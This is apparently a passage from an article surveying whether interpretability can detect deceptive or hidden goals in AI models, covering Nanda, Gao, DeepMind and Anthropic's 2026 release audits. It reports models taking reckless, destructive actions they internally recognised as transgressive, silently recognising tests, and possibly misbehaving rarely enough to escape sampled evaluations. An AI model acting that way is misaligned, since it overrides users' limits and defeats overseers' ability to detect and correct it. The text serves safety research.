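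One reason is the difficulty Steiner described with curve detectors. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule one out. Superposition and the errors of existing tools add to the difficulty, even if the model does not try to hide anything. Nanda is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

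A commenter proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around the problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, where any deception would have to be. This is a version of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace the network. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they are meant to explain.

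Nanda still wants interpretability in the portfolio because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods, such as reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If three checks each miss 10% of deceptive models and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of deceptive models get past all three, which is Nanda's standard. If all three miss the same models, the figure stays at 10%. Independence is hard to establish, since a model that is good at deception may be good at avoiding all three checks.

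A chatbot's internal activity may be a better guide to its aims than what it says about them because, as another commenter noted, companies put a lot of effort into training chatbots to sound friendly. This advantage would shrink if developers also trained models to pass checks on their internal activity.

In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as simple and boring tools that work. Probes are small classifiers that learn to detect something, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. Nanda no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, and did not expect anything else to do so.

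### Pragmatic or ambitious?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that by the end of 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and was measuring progress with "proxy tasks", practical tests that stand in for a problem expected in future models. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who do not know the goal try to find it.

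The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. A sparse autoencoder is software that represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that people can name. For much of 2024, the team tried to make this representation more accurate while using fewer features. But some error always remained, and nobody knew how to judge from its size how useful the features were. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

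Proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, a lie detector might react only when a model openly states that it should lie. It could then get an excellent score on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information and may suggest the wrong explanation. A proper debugger shows what is happening inside the program and can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao expects this to matter most for questions that outward behaviour cannot settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

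Gao's second reason is that future models will probably be very different from current ones. People who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working. Gao compares working without that knowledge to switching vaguely relevant settings on and off until broken software runs again.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure the progress of ambitious research. For example, they can replace part of a model's internal activity with what their explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time. In 2022, the circuit for one simple behaviour included over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while OpenAI's specially trained sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour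 of similar complexity.

The first commenter on the essay replied that full understanding is unattainable because nobody can hold all of a model's detail in mind. Even someone answering one question at a time, with plenty of time for each, would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. This is a good objection for most questions about a language model, but it does not apply to every question, because the filter for "7391" determines what the program can print without anyone examining the table behind it. The commenter added that if ambitious research settles for answers that are merely well supported, it becomes hard to distinguish from pragmatic research.

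The practical disagreement is fairly small. DeepMind's team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop, and the commenter likes most of the ambitious projects. But DeepMind's team would judge even ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks, whereas Gao wants explanations that pass increasingly strict tests of faithfulness. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both, argues that each side has noticed something important and missed something else.

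### A brain scan by 2027

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was the most optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he described the long-term aim as a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, but he worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

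Amodei's reasons were recent progress and the limits of testing models from the outside. Developers can find ways around a model's safeguards only by trying prompts, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in the earlier model Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the 30 million were at most about 3% of the total.

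Anthropic also ran a version of Olah's auditing game, in which several teams identified a planted flaw, some of them using interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find, whereas an auditor of a new model doesn't know whether it has one.

A brain scan of a model would be valuable even if it could not prove that the model has no bad aims. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden bad aim, and that a scan detects 90 of these and never raises a false alarm. Of the 910 models with a clean result, 10 still have a bad aim, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 1.1%. Researchers would have to measure the detection rate on flaws they had planted, and a scan may be worse at finding aims that a model has developed by itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept the comparison with medical scans but draw the opposite lesson,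 noting that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active and does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

### Release audits in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic regularly used interpretability in its pre-release model audits. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (two versions of one model with different safeguards) described software that monitored the model's internal activity for things the model had not put into words, such as awareness that its behaviour was misaligned. In tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Auditors could not easily have distinguished this from a simple mistake by looking at behaviour alone. The difference matters because teaching a model which actions are forbidden will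 not help much if it already knows.

The audit also found that the model often recognised tests and did not always mention this. Its awareness that something was grading its work increased during training and was lower in real use. Anthropic tested whether the model could deliberately take an action very rarely. This ability would let misbehaviour escape most sampling, since a model that misbehaves on one in a million inputs has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 random tests.

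Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sums up the risk from misalignment as "low". It argues in degrees of likelihood throughout and does not certify that the models are safe. The report considers it very unlikely that the models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. The alignment assessment is one of four arguments for this claim, along with experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

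In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". Anthropic had become less certain after disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Two months later, the audit of Mythos 5.2 used the model's internal activity to estimate how often its awareness of a test affected its behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence connected this awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the conversations reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic published almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the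 model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The size of the effect depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it never misbehaves when this awareness affects its choices, and behaves in the other 57% of tests as it would in real use. If the affected tests are random, the true rate of misbehaviour is the measured rate divided by 0.57, or about 1.75 times as high. But if they are exactly the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the measured rate could be zero whatever the true rate is. Repeating the tests with the awareness suppressed, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, is one way to distinguish these cases.
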